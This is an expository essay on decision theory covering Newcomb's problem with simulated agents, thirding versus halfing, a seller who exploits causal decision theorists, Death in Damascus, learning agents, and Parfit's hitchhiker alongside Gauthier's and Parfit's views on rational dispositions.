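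Programs pose a problem for the claim that accurate prediction requires simulation. In 2006, Neal argued that anyone who doubted this claim had to suggest how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. A predictor that has the source code of a short program can prove, without running it, that it takes one box. No instance of the agent then exists in the predictor's machine. An agent that knows this has $s = 0$, and causal decision theory tells it to take both boxes. The theory's advice therefore depends on how the predictor works, even if the predictor is never wrong. A program that follows this advice gets $1,000,000 if the predictor runs it and $1,000 if the predictor instead proves what it will do.

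Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest a reply for the causal agent. Perhaps an agent should decide whether to identify with something based only on how that thing behaves. A perfect forecast always matches the agent's act, so the agent might treat the forecast as a copy of itself, whatever process produced it. This brings the agent close to functional decision theory, but Cooper and colleagues note that a functional decision theorist sets the prediction and the physical act together, while their causal agent thinks it controls only one of them and is unsure which.

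The reply stretches the idea of self-locating belief a long way. An agent in front of the boxes can reasonably wonder whether it is running on the predictor's machine, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the agent to wonder whether it is the last line of a proof.

### What the simulation has to want

The simulation never gets any money. The predictor will probably shut it down as soon as it has chosen, so its choice has a point only if it wants the original to be rich. Neal acknowledges in a 2006 paper that the argument assumes the simulated "you" has sympathy for the real one, or that both intended to give the money to charity. In a comment under the 2005 post, Aaronson also says that the simulation's goal is, by assumption, to maximise the real person's earnings.

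Suppose an instance that learned it was the simulation would value each of the original's dollars at $c$ dollars of its own. With equal credence in being either instance, one-boxing is better by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1{,}000{,}000\,c-1{,}000),$$

which is positive when $c$ is above 0.001. A tenth of a cent of concern per dollar is enough. If $c$ is zero, one-boxing is worse by $500 and causal decision theory recommends both boxes, as it does in the ordinary problem.

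Neal thinks it would be bizarre, and perhaps not even coherent, for the simulation to be completely indifferent to the original. The simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the original's, and it is never certain that it isn't the original. A person also changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future. This is persuasive about people, but a selfish person could answer that they expect to become their future self but not the original.

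Whether a program and its simulation share a goal depends on what the program's owner wrote. If the goal is to maximise the balance of a particular bank account, both instances share it, and the simulation has good reason to take one box. If the goal is to maximise the reward that this running process receives, the two instances have different goals. An owner who expects the program to reason causally and to face predictors would do better to write the first kind of goal.

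### Two ways to divide credence

It is natural for an agent to give equal credence to being real and being the simulation if the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, but real predictors may not. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, so a one-boxing policy is worth $750,000 and a two-boxing policy $251,000. They model this predictor with a coin toss. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the box full half the time on heads and always on tails, or 75% of the time overall.

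The agent could now be in any of three positions: the original after heads, the original after tails, or the simulation after tails. Deciding how likely it is to be the simulation raises the same puzzle as the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. The question is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

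David Lewis answered 1/2, because Beauty knew in advance that she would wake whatever happened, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. The philosopher Adam Elga answered 1/3, because if researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of wakings would follow heads. Neal's 2006 paper tests the two answers with a bet that Beauty can accept each time she wakes, which pays $2 if the coin landed tails and costs $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she gains $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, an average gain of 50 cents per experiment. If Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/3, she expects to gain from each bet and accepts. If she gives it 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents each time, and declines if she considers only the bet in front of her.

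For the 75% predictor, the first rule ("halfing") gives tails a probability of 1/2, split equally between the two instances, so the agent is the simulation with probability 1/4. The second rule ("thirding") gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Causal decision theory recommends one-boxing under both rules, because its expected payoff is higher by $249,250 under halfing and by about $332,667 under thirding.

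The choice of rule matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it simulates the agent with probability $t$ and otherwise fills the box at random. Judged in advance, a one-boxing policy beats a two-boxing policy by $1{,}000{,}000\,t - 1{,}000$ dollars, so it is better when $t$ exceeds 0.001. Under thirding, the causal agent's probability of being the simulation is $t/(1+t)$, and one-boxing is better by

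$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,t-1{,}000}{1+t},$$

which is positive in exactly the same cases. Under halfing, the probability is $t/2$ and one-boxing is better only when $t$ exceeds about 0.002. If the predictor simulates the agent 0.15% of the time, a halfing causal agent takes both boxes although one-boxing is the better policy.

Thirding works because the expected number of instances, and so of choices, is $1+t$. Multiplying the gain per choice by this number gives the gain of the policy. With the 75% predictor, 1.5 times $332,667 is $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000. This makes thirding convenient for a causal agent, but it doesn't show that the probability of heads is 1/3. A committed halfer could reply that a belief should follow the evidence, and that good results from acting on a belief aren't evidence that it is true.

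### Predictions that depend on the policy in other ways

Cooper and colleagues examine how far the method extends by describing predictions with a *dependence function*, which maps the agent's policy to the probability of each forecast. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, a predictor that runs the agent's program once forecasts one-boxing with probability $F(p) = p$. For the 75% predictor, $F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$. A dependence function can also describe another person who reasons similarly to the agent.

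Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

$$F(p)=\tfrac{1}{6}+2p^2-\tfrac{4}{3}p^3.$$

The same formula would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora is not running anyone's code, but Dorothea can reason as if there were seven instances of herself, six of them simulated by Theodora. Under thirding, the probability that she is one of those six is 6/7.

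This translation into simulations works only for some dependence functions. If a predictor runs a program $N$ times, the probability of any pattern of results is a product of $N$ act probabilities. Summing over the patterns gives a polynomial in those probabilities. Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function if and only if it is a polynomial in the act probabilities that can be written with no negative coefficients. In these cases, causal decision theory with thirding always allows the policy that is best in advance.

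For other functions that are continuous (without jumps), models with more and more simulations approximate the function as closely as one likes, and some sequence of policies allowed in those models approaches the best policies in the original problem. If the function is also differentiable (with a well-defined slope everywhere), the agent can do without simulations and instead weight each position by how strongly the thing in that position responds to the agent's policy, a rule called "Generalised Generalised Thirding" in the paper. The best policy is again among those allowed. In a second version of the twins' story, where the dependence function contains a square root, one choice of weights gives Dorothea a 5/6 probability of being Theodora, and the causal calculation then correctly favours cooperation.

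The weights are not unique, however. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation each time and ignored it, Dorothea's probability of being herself would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the causal advice would be the same. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of beliefs would work, and say that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. That is a reasonable mathematical project, but it weakens the philosophical argument. When a predictor really runs the program, the number of instances is a matter of fact. Otherwise, the agent picks a number that makes the calculation come out right, and a two-boxer has no reason to accept that number.

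### Why the best policy is one of several

The theorems show only that causal decision theory allows the best policy, not that it recommends it. This distinction makes no difference in Newcomb's problem with a single simulation, because one-boxing gains the same amount whatever the other instance does, but it matters when the predictor runs several simulations.

Neal's 2026 article considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The agent can randomise, and each instance does so independently, taking one box with probability $p$. An instance is the original with probability 1/4. If it is a simulation, its choice affects the forecast only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. One-boxing is therefore better by

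$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2p(1-p)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1{,}000.$$

At $p \approx 0.99983$ this is zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either act and is willing to randomise. Randomising at this $p$ is also the best policy to choose in advance. It yields an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box, because the original occasionally gets the extra $1,000 while the majority almost never changes. Neal takes the eight cents as proof that the instances should not think of themselves as a single person who must always make the same choice.

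At $p = 0$, the formula equals −$250. An agent that is sure every instance will take both boxes knows that one simulation choosing differently cannot change the majority, so it takes both boxes too. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. This is consistent with causal decision theory, because no instance could do better by changing only its own choice. The formula also equals zero at $p \approx 0.00017$, which is the worst policy of all.

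Dorothea has the same problem. The causal calculation allows her to cooperate with probability 0.88, the best policy, which is worth about 2.19. It also allows her never to cooperate, which is worth about 2.08, or to cooperate with probability 0.36, the worst policy, which is worth about 1.68.

Cooper and colleagues use a version of causal decision theory in which a policy is acceptable, or "ratifiable", if an agent that expects to follow it has no better act available. The agent considers changing only its current act and treats the acts of its other instances as fixed. With thirding, a policy passes this test if no small shift in it would raise its value as judged in advance. The best policy always passes, but so does a policy that only a large change would improve. Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) draws the same distinction and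 proves that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for being the best policy.

The instances are like teammates who share a payoff and cannot talk to each other. A bad arrangement can be a Nash equilibrium for them, just as demands of 10 and 10 are in the ten-dollar game. An agent that selects a whole policy changes all its instances at once, so it never gets stuck in a bad equilibrium. A causal agent could add a rule to follow the best policy its theory allows, but it would then be comparing policies by their value in advance, which self-locating beliefs were supposed to make unnecessary.

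### A forecast that jumps

With some predictors, the best policy is not among those allowed. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent that receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor checked whether there was any chance that the agent would drink it, and poisoned the wine if there was. Drinking safe wine is worth 1 to the agent, leaving the bottle 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink. Any policy that drinks with probability $p > 0$ is worth $-100p$.

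But suppose the agent expects to follow the best policy. The wine is then safe. If the agent is the original, drinking gains it 1. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the original will leave the bottle alone whether or not the wine is poisoned. Under causal decision theory the agent should therefore drink, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

Changing the probabilities cannot fix this, because the proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, the theory must assign some probability to being an exact copy of the agent whenever such a copy exists, and treat that copy as more likely to do whatever the agent does. Second, it must assign zero probability to situations that never arise under the agent's policy, such as facing poisoned wine when the agent never drinks.

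The dependence function here jumps from "safe" to "poisoned" as soon as the probability of drinking, $p$, rises above zero. A predictor that only ran the program could not produce this jump, because a finite number of runs will usually miss a one-in-a-billion chance of drinking. A predictor with the source code can look for any branch that leads to drinking. The simulation argument is therefore weakest when the predictor makes the fullest use of the code.

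The theorems also assume that instances randomise independently, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary too. A predictor that has the seed for the program's random number generator can violate it.

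## A seller who fills the boxes against a prediction of the buyer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who, unlike Newcomb's predictor, gains by forecasting well. A buyer may purchase one of two closed boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box it expected the buyer not to take, so both boxes hold $3 if it expected no purchase. Both sides believe the forecast is right 75% of the time, and the buyer cares only about how much money it makes on average.

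### Two valuations of the same box

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be the buyer's probabilities, before it chooses, that the seller forecast a purchase of box 1, of box 2, or of neither. Box 1 holds money unless the seller forecast box 1, so the probability that it is full is $p_0+p_2$. For box 2 the probability is $p_0+p_1$. Together they come to

$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\ \ge\ 1,$$

so at least one box has a chance of 1/2 or better of being full. After the $1 price, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The buyer cannot affect yesterday's forecast, so causal decision theory uses these probabilities and recommends a purchase, whatever the buyer believes about the forecast.

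But the box it buys is empty 75% of the time. The buyer gains $2 on a quarter of purchases and loses $1 on the rest, an average loss of $0.25. A buyer that uses evidential decision theory takes this into account and refuses both boxes. One that uses functional decision theory also refuses, because setting its program's output to "box 1" changes the likely forecast too. Once the causal buyer has paid, even it values the box at only 75 cents, because it can now treat its own choice as evidence about the forecast.

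The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If it predicts the buyer's choice of box correctly 51% of the time, it can put $2.02 in the other box. A causal buyer values at least one box at $1.01 or more and pays $1 for it, while the seller pays out about 99 cents on average. Humans may be predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, the seller can predict perfectly and earn $1 on every sale.

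The buyer's theory of choice explains only part of why it does badly. If the seller knew nothing about the buyer and filled one box at random, buying either box would gain 50 cents on average. Against a seller with 75% accuracy, a predictable buyer can do no better than refuse and get nothing. That 50-cent difference comes from the rules of the game, whatever theory the buyer uses. The causal buyer loses another 25 cents on average because its theory tells it to buy.

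### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper illustrated the underlying problem in 1978 with an old story, which Armendt (2019) quotes in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that the appointment was always there. Gibbard and Harper add that Death uses an appointment book written weeks earlier from very reliable predictions, and that the man knows this.

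In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu assigns 10 to survival and 0 to death. If $q$ is the man's probability that the book names Damascus, then going to Aleppo is worth $10q$ and staying in Damascus is worth $10(1-q)$. Suppose Death's predictions are 90% accurate. Once the man settles on Aleppo, he should be 90% sure that the book names Aleppo, so Aleppo is worth 1 and Damascus is worth 9. If he changes his mind, the values switch, and he has the same reason to change it back.

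A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent that expects to make it. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who developed evidential decision theory, introduced the idea to bring that theory's advice closer to that of causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem. Neither city is a ratifiable choice in Death in Damascus.

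None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable either. Each row of the table shows the expected gain from each option, with the boxes held fixed, for a buyer that has already decided on the option at the left.

| Settled on | Box 1 | Box 2 | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Box 1** | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |
| **Box 2** | at least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| **No box** | at least $1.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |

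The bottom row is awkward for evidential decision theorists because a buyer that refuses has good evidence that both boxes are full, yet buys neither, much as the one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind. But refusing costs nothing, whereas the man in Damascus has no safe option.

### Deliberating until the odds settle

Armendt argues that a causal agent should choose using all its relevant beliefs at the time of choice, including what it has learned from its own deliberation. As the man leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better. Under plausible assumptions, he ends up assigning probability one half to Death being in each city. Both cities then look equally good, so he has to break the tie somehow.

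The same view leads Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, to reject Oesterheld and Conitzer's account of what causal decision theory recommends. He thinks they apply the theory to the beliefs the buyer has before deliberating. On his version, the buyer should remain undecided rather than buy a particular box or refuse.

A buyer evenly split between the two boxes thinks each has at least an even chance of being full, so it values each at $0.50 or more and refusing at nothing. Its deliberation therefore ends in a tie between the boxes rather than a refusal. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer will break the tie, the buyer gains $0.50 on average and does better than an evidential buyer that refuses. If the seller can foresee it with 75% accuracy, the buyer loses $0.25 on average. The indecision isn't stable for a buyer that knows this, because it values being undecided at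 −$0.25 but still values each box at +$0.50.

Schwarz accepts that no option is stable against a seller who can foresee the outcome. He finds refusing intuitively better than buying, but could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids either option here. Refusing protects the buyer's money, but it does not follow from the requirement to maximise causal expected utility at the time of choice.

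A deterministic program is in this position, because its tie-breaking rule is part of its code. Simon Huttegger developed a framework for Newcomb's problem in which deliberation brings causal and evidential advice together, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends it to unstable problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Huttegger notes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A seller who has the buyer's code may well have this advantage.

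### Tossing a coin

If the buyer chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict, the buyer gains 50 cents on average, and the choice to toss is ratifiable. Tossing a coin also gives the man in Damascus an even chance of survival. But causal decision theory never strictly prefers the coin.

Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection by adding a merchant who charges a small fee for a coin toss that even Death cannot predict. Lu values the coin at 5 minus the fee, and the two cities at $10q$ and $10(1-q)$. The cities' values average 5, so at least one is always worth 5 or more. A causal agent therefore never pays for the coin, even though it would raise the agent's chance of survival from perhaps 10% to 50%. Lu defends the causal answer by arguing that a Death who can foresee everything except a coin toss needs explaining, and that the intuition in favour of the coin weakens once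 someone tries to explain it.

The free coin has a similar problem in the sale. A program that follows causal decision theory and breaks ties alphabetically never tosses it, and the seller can exploit that program every time. Adding a cent to one box may also remove the tie that made tossing acceptable.

The seller can also discourage randomising by leaving both boxes empty whenever it predicts a coin toss, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest. A buyer that expects to toss would then rather keep its dollar, so tossing is no longer ratifiable. Some causal buyers would refuse to trade with this seller, because they would think both boxes were probably empty. A seller who can watch the buyer decide can discourage tossing more reliably by removing the money if it sees a toss. Tossing then causes a loss of $1, so a causal buyer doesn't toss and faces the same choice as in the original sale.

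A causal theorist could insist that a rational buyer must be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no deterministic program with public source code could then follow causal decision theory, which would be a strange restriction on a theory of rational choice.

Wondering whether it is the seller's simulation does not help the buyer either. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of the sale in which only one box contains $3, and the seller decides which by simulating the buyer. If the simulation and the original can randomise independently, the best policy is to take each box half the time, and this is the only policy their causal agent accepts. If they cannot, the best policy is to take neither box. The causal agent still takes one, because it expects to profit from whichever box it thinks the simulation is less likely to take.

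### Refusing by foresight

A causal buyer loses money even when it can foresee the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes its forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The causal buyer knows that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It has then lost money for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.

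Foresight doesn't help the buyer, because it never makes refusing look better on Tuesday. The more confident the buyer is that it will pick box 1 and find it empty, the more it values box 2.

The buyer could instead follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday. It would then keep its 20 cents, since refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel. But the forecast was already fixed on Monday, so buying a box would still look better than refusing, and the buyer would still lose 25 cents on average. As in Newcomb's problem, committing to refuse makes causal sense only before the forecast is made.

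Moving the commitment earlier creates a different problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has its brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent must follow the plan it would have committed to at its first decision, it should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes after the scan, so it should take both. A causal theorist will find it hard to accept that a decision about a peppermint should change how many boxes the agent takes.

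A more promising change lets the buyer use a range of probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of money in each box anywhere from 25% to 75% and judges every option by its worst case. Each box then has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, so the buyer refuses. In Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more than taking one at every probability. This preserves causal decision theory's dominance principle. The drawback is that the buyer would also refuse the same boxes from a harmless seller if it were equally unsure of the odds.

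### Whether losing money shows irrationality

David Lewis's defence of two-boxers, that they got the most their boxes allowed, does not apply to the sale. In three purchases out of four, the causal buyer gets an empty box, when it could have done better with the same boxes by refusing to buy.

The causal theorist can still say that the purchase was reasonable given the buyer's beliefs and that people often lose reasonable bets. This is unconvincing because the buyer can predict the losses, so they are not bad luck. A defender can also dismiss the Monday offer by judging each choice separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common view that a sequence of choices is rational if every choice in it is. But Dutch books are among the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept them for that purpose and ignore them here.

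They also point out that causal agents who change their minds in Newcomb's problem have an excuse, because they can no longer influence what is in the opaque box once the forecast is made. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the sale. Schwarz thinks that paying the 20 cents is fine for someone who knows they would otherwise "stupidly" buy a box. On that view the mistake is Tuesday's purchase, and Oesterheld and Conitzer agree.

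### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The sale is a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if a player in such a game would get $v$ in equilibrium without simulating its opponent, it gets at least $v$ in every equilibrium when it can simulate, whatever the simulation costs. The opponent never gets more than it did before. This is because the simulator can always play its old strategy without simulating, which guarantees it $v$.

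In their example, each player picks a number from 1 to $N$. The simulator wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 to the other player if they don't. With ten numbers and no simulation, both players choose at random and the simulator loses 0.8 on average. If simulation is free, the simulator wins 1 every time.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that both players choose strategically, whereas the seller in the two-box sale follows a known rule. A seller free to choose what to put in the boxes would leave both empty, and a buyer who understood this would refuse to buy. The seller can profit only because the buyer trusts it to put $3 in at least one box.

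Most bargains are not zero-sum, because both sides gain from an agreement, and in such games the ability to simulate can hurt the simulator. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' games, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when simulation is impossible. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the other player switches actions, knowing that the simulator will see this and adapt. In that equilibrium, the simulator gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

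### What a learning agent can settle on

Some agents learn from the rewards they receive instead of reasoning from a decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learners that estimate the reward of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. The rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. For example, human drivers may cut off a type of self-driving car they know is timid, so careful driving brings less reward once the cars have a reputation for it.

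Their main theorem is about learners that almost always take the action that looks best in the long run, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such a learner's policy does converge, its limit is a ratifiable policy. Otherwise, the estimates would eventually show that another action was better, and the learner would move towards it.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that one-boxes with probability $p$ averages $10p$ when it takes one box and $10p+5$ when it takes both. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. But taking both boxes pays 5 more at every $p$, so the learner can settle only on two-boxing. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the only ratifiable policy, choosing each city half the time, is also the best one.

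The two-box sale falls between these cases. Suppose the seller forecasts by running the learner's policy once, with independent random numbers, and fills the boxes by the original rule. The only ratifiable policy is to buy box 1 half the time and box 2 the other half, which earns 50 cents on average. But the best policy is to choose box 1, box 2 and refusal with probability 1/3 each. The seller then fills each box two thirds of the time, so a purchase earns $1 on average. The learner buys two thirds of the time, so it earns about 67 cents on average. It cannot settle on this policy, because it would learn that buying earns $1 and refusing earns nothing, and would stop refusing.

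A learner may also never settle. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists if rewards change continuously with the policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. One common type takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a shrinking share of random experiments, so it can never keep to the even split that Death in Damascus requires. Another type gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimated values. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, it usually found the right mixture if it reduced its randomness slowly. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which this second type almost surely never converges.

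Independent randomness helps learners as it helps the buyer with a coin. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) discusses a simplified version of the sale and measures a learner by its *regret*, which is how much less it earns than some alternative would have. A learner that can randomise independently of how the rewards are set can make its average regret per round shrink to zero. The paper argues that artificial agents can almost always randomise this way in practice, since an adversary would need more than the source code to predict them, but calls it odd for a theory of learning to depend on randomisation. Regret is also a doubtful measure when rewards respond to the policy. A buyer that always refuses a perfect forecaster loses no money, yet it has a regret of $2 per round because both boxes are always full.

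*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, including ones in which the environment responds to its policy. The learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. It finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, which Bell and colleagues' learners cannot settle on because they assign values to single actions.

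## Paying after being trusted: Parfit's hitchhiker and the trust game

The seller in the two-box sale profits because the buyer is predictable, but in other bargains the agent itself gains from being predictable, because nobody will deal with it otherwise. Suppose a hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the hitchhiker promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy and will drive on after detecting one. Yudkowsky and Soares use these figures in *Functional Decision Theory* and count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

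In the milder version that the philosopher Derek Parfit told in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), his car breaks down at midnight and he risks only a night in the desert. He cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. A program is in much the same position if the driver can read its source code.

Suppose the trip costs the driver $100 in fuel and time. Compared with no ride, each side gains:

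| | Agent | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| **No ride** | $0 | $0 |
| **Ride, agent pays** | $999,000 | $900 |
| **Ride, agent refuses to pay** | $1,000,000 | −$100 |

Both sides prefer a paid ride to no ride, which is the disagreement outcome, but the driver has to act first.

### Why the agent refuses once it is in town

Once the agent is in town, paying costs $1,000 and cannot affect whether the driver stopped, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory also recommends refusing, although the two theories give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem. The agent already knows that the driver rescued it, so the probability of rescue is 1 whether it pays or not.

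Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker sees the result of the forecast before choosing whether to pay. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) therefore includes an influence of the driver's forecast on the payment in its causal graph.

An agent that understands its own reasoning knows in the desert that it will refuse to pay once it is rescued. It therefore cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves without it. Parfit argues that he cannot escape this by deciding in the desert to keep the promise, even though that decision would get him home, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

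If the driver is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent, an agent that would pay gains 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 on average. An agent that would refuse gains 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, because it gets a ride only when the driver makes a mistake. The paying agent does better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare Parfit's hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the other. The agent's payoffs are the same as the hitchhiker's, yet many people would pay the driver in the first problem and take both boxes in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains this, since the hitchhiker story involves death and a betrayed rescuer, while the other involves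 money left on a table.

Refusing to pay would betray the driver, and that may be a reason to pay. The driver spent $100 relying on a promise, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay may therefore be making a moral judgement, which is weak evidence about whether paying is rational for a self-interested agent.

### Choosing a policy before the forecast

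Policy selection gives the agent a reason to pay that does not depend on morality. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that ranks complete rules for responding to observations, picks the best one, and then applies it to what it observes. The hitchhiker has to choose only if it reaches town, so it compares two policies, "pay if in town" and "refuse if in town". The first is worth $989,010 and the second $10,000. When the agent arrives, it follows the first policy and pays, without recalculating now that it knows it is safe. This is why such theories are called "updateless". Wei Dai proposed the best-known one in 2009.

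Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent choosing among policies can always imitate one that responds to each observation as it comes, because doing so is itself a policy. The second agent cannot always imitate the first, so policy selection never does worse when judged in advance. This is a strong argument for an owner choosing which program to write. It is less persuasive to a critic who asks what the agent should do in town, because the $989,010 is an average that includes being left in the desert, and the agent now knows it was not left there.

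Yudkowsky and Soares reply that accurate information can harm an agent that updates on it. Suppose an evidential agent could arrange to decide whether to pay without learning whether it was in town, and the driver predicted that decision. Paying would then be good evidence of rescue, so the agent would pay, and its expected gain would rise from $10,000 to $989,010. It would therefore give up as much as $979,010 to avoid learning where it was. A policy selector would gain nothing from avoiding this information, because it pays either way.

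As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows causal decision theory would bind itself to pay before the driver copies its code, but would see no point in binding itself afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein object that the theory's advice changes although the agent's preferences do not. They therefore combine policy selection with functional decision theory's treatment of predictions, which covers even a prediction made from an old copy of the code.

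An agent that follows causal decision theory has a reason to pay if it might be the driver's simulation, just as it has a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), defended paying as part of an argument that morality is rational. He contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always does whatever is best for themselves, with a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps to fair agreements even when breaking them would benefit them more. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser towards others who are similarly disposed, because this brings the highest utility achievable in practice when dealing with them. Once someone has the disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

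The argument assumes that people can partly detect each other's intentions. Otherwise, an agent would do even better by appearing trustworthy and then breaking promises whenever that was profitable. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says that Gauthier ruled this out by claiming that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. Publishing source code makes a program more transparent than any person, as long as the published code is what eventually runs.

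Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes a case with the same structure. Two farmers would each do better by helping each other harvest. One farmer's crops are ready next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will lose nothing by not returning the help. He feels no affection for his neighbour, who is a good judge of sincerity. If he considers only the consequences of each act when the time comes, he will not return the help. The neighbour knows this, so they harvest separately and both do worse.

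Gauthier denies that a rational person must settle for harvesting alone in the way that a poor liar must do without the benefits of lying. He argues that being rational means choosing among possible acts for the best reasons, and is not a handicap that limits which acts are possible. He finds it troubling if someone who chooses well in this way should expect a worse life as a result.

Gauthier's solution is to judge whole courses of action. The farmer can choose to give a sincere assurance and then help, or to give no assurance. He cannot plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it, though he might still break it later. Assuring and helping is the better of the two courses he can choose, and Gauthier takes this as the farmer's reason to help when the time comes. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay.

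### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit agrees that the hitchhiker would be better off being trustworthy, but he argues that such cases do not refute the Self-interest Theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. On this theory, people should become trustworthy if they can, because this would be better for them, but it is still irrational to make the later payment.

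Parfit supports this with a story in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug is rational even though what the man does under its influence is irrational, and Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". The story is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it cannot be irrational.

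Gauthier answered that the mad behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then adds that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does, so he achieves nothing if he burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it results from a state that was worth being in, but Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

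So they agree about which disposition to acquire. They disagree about whether a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational.

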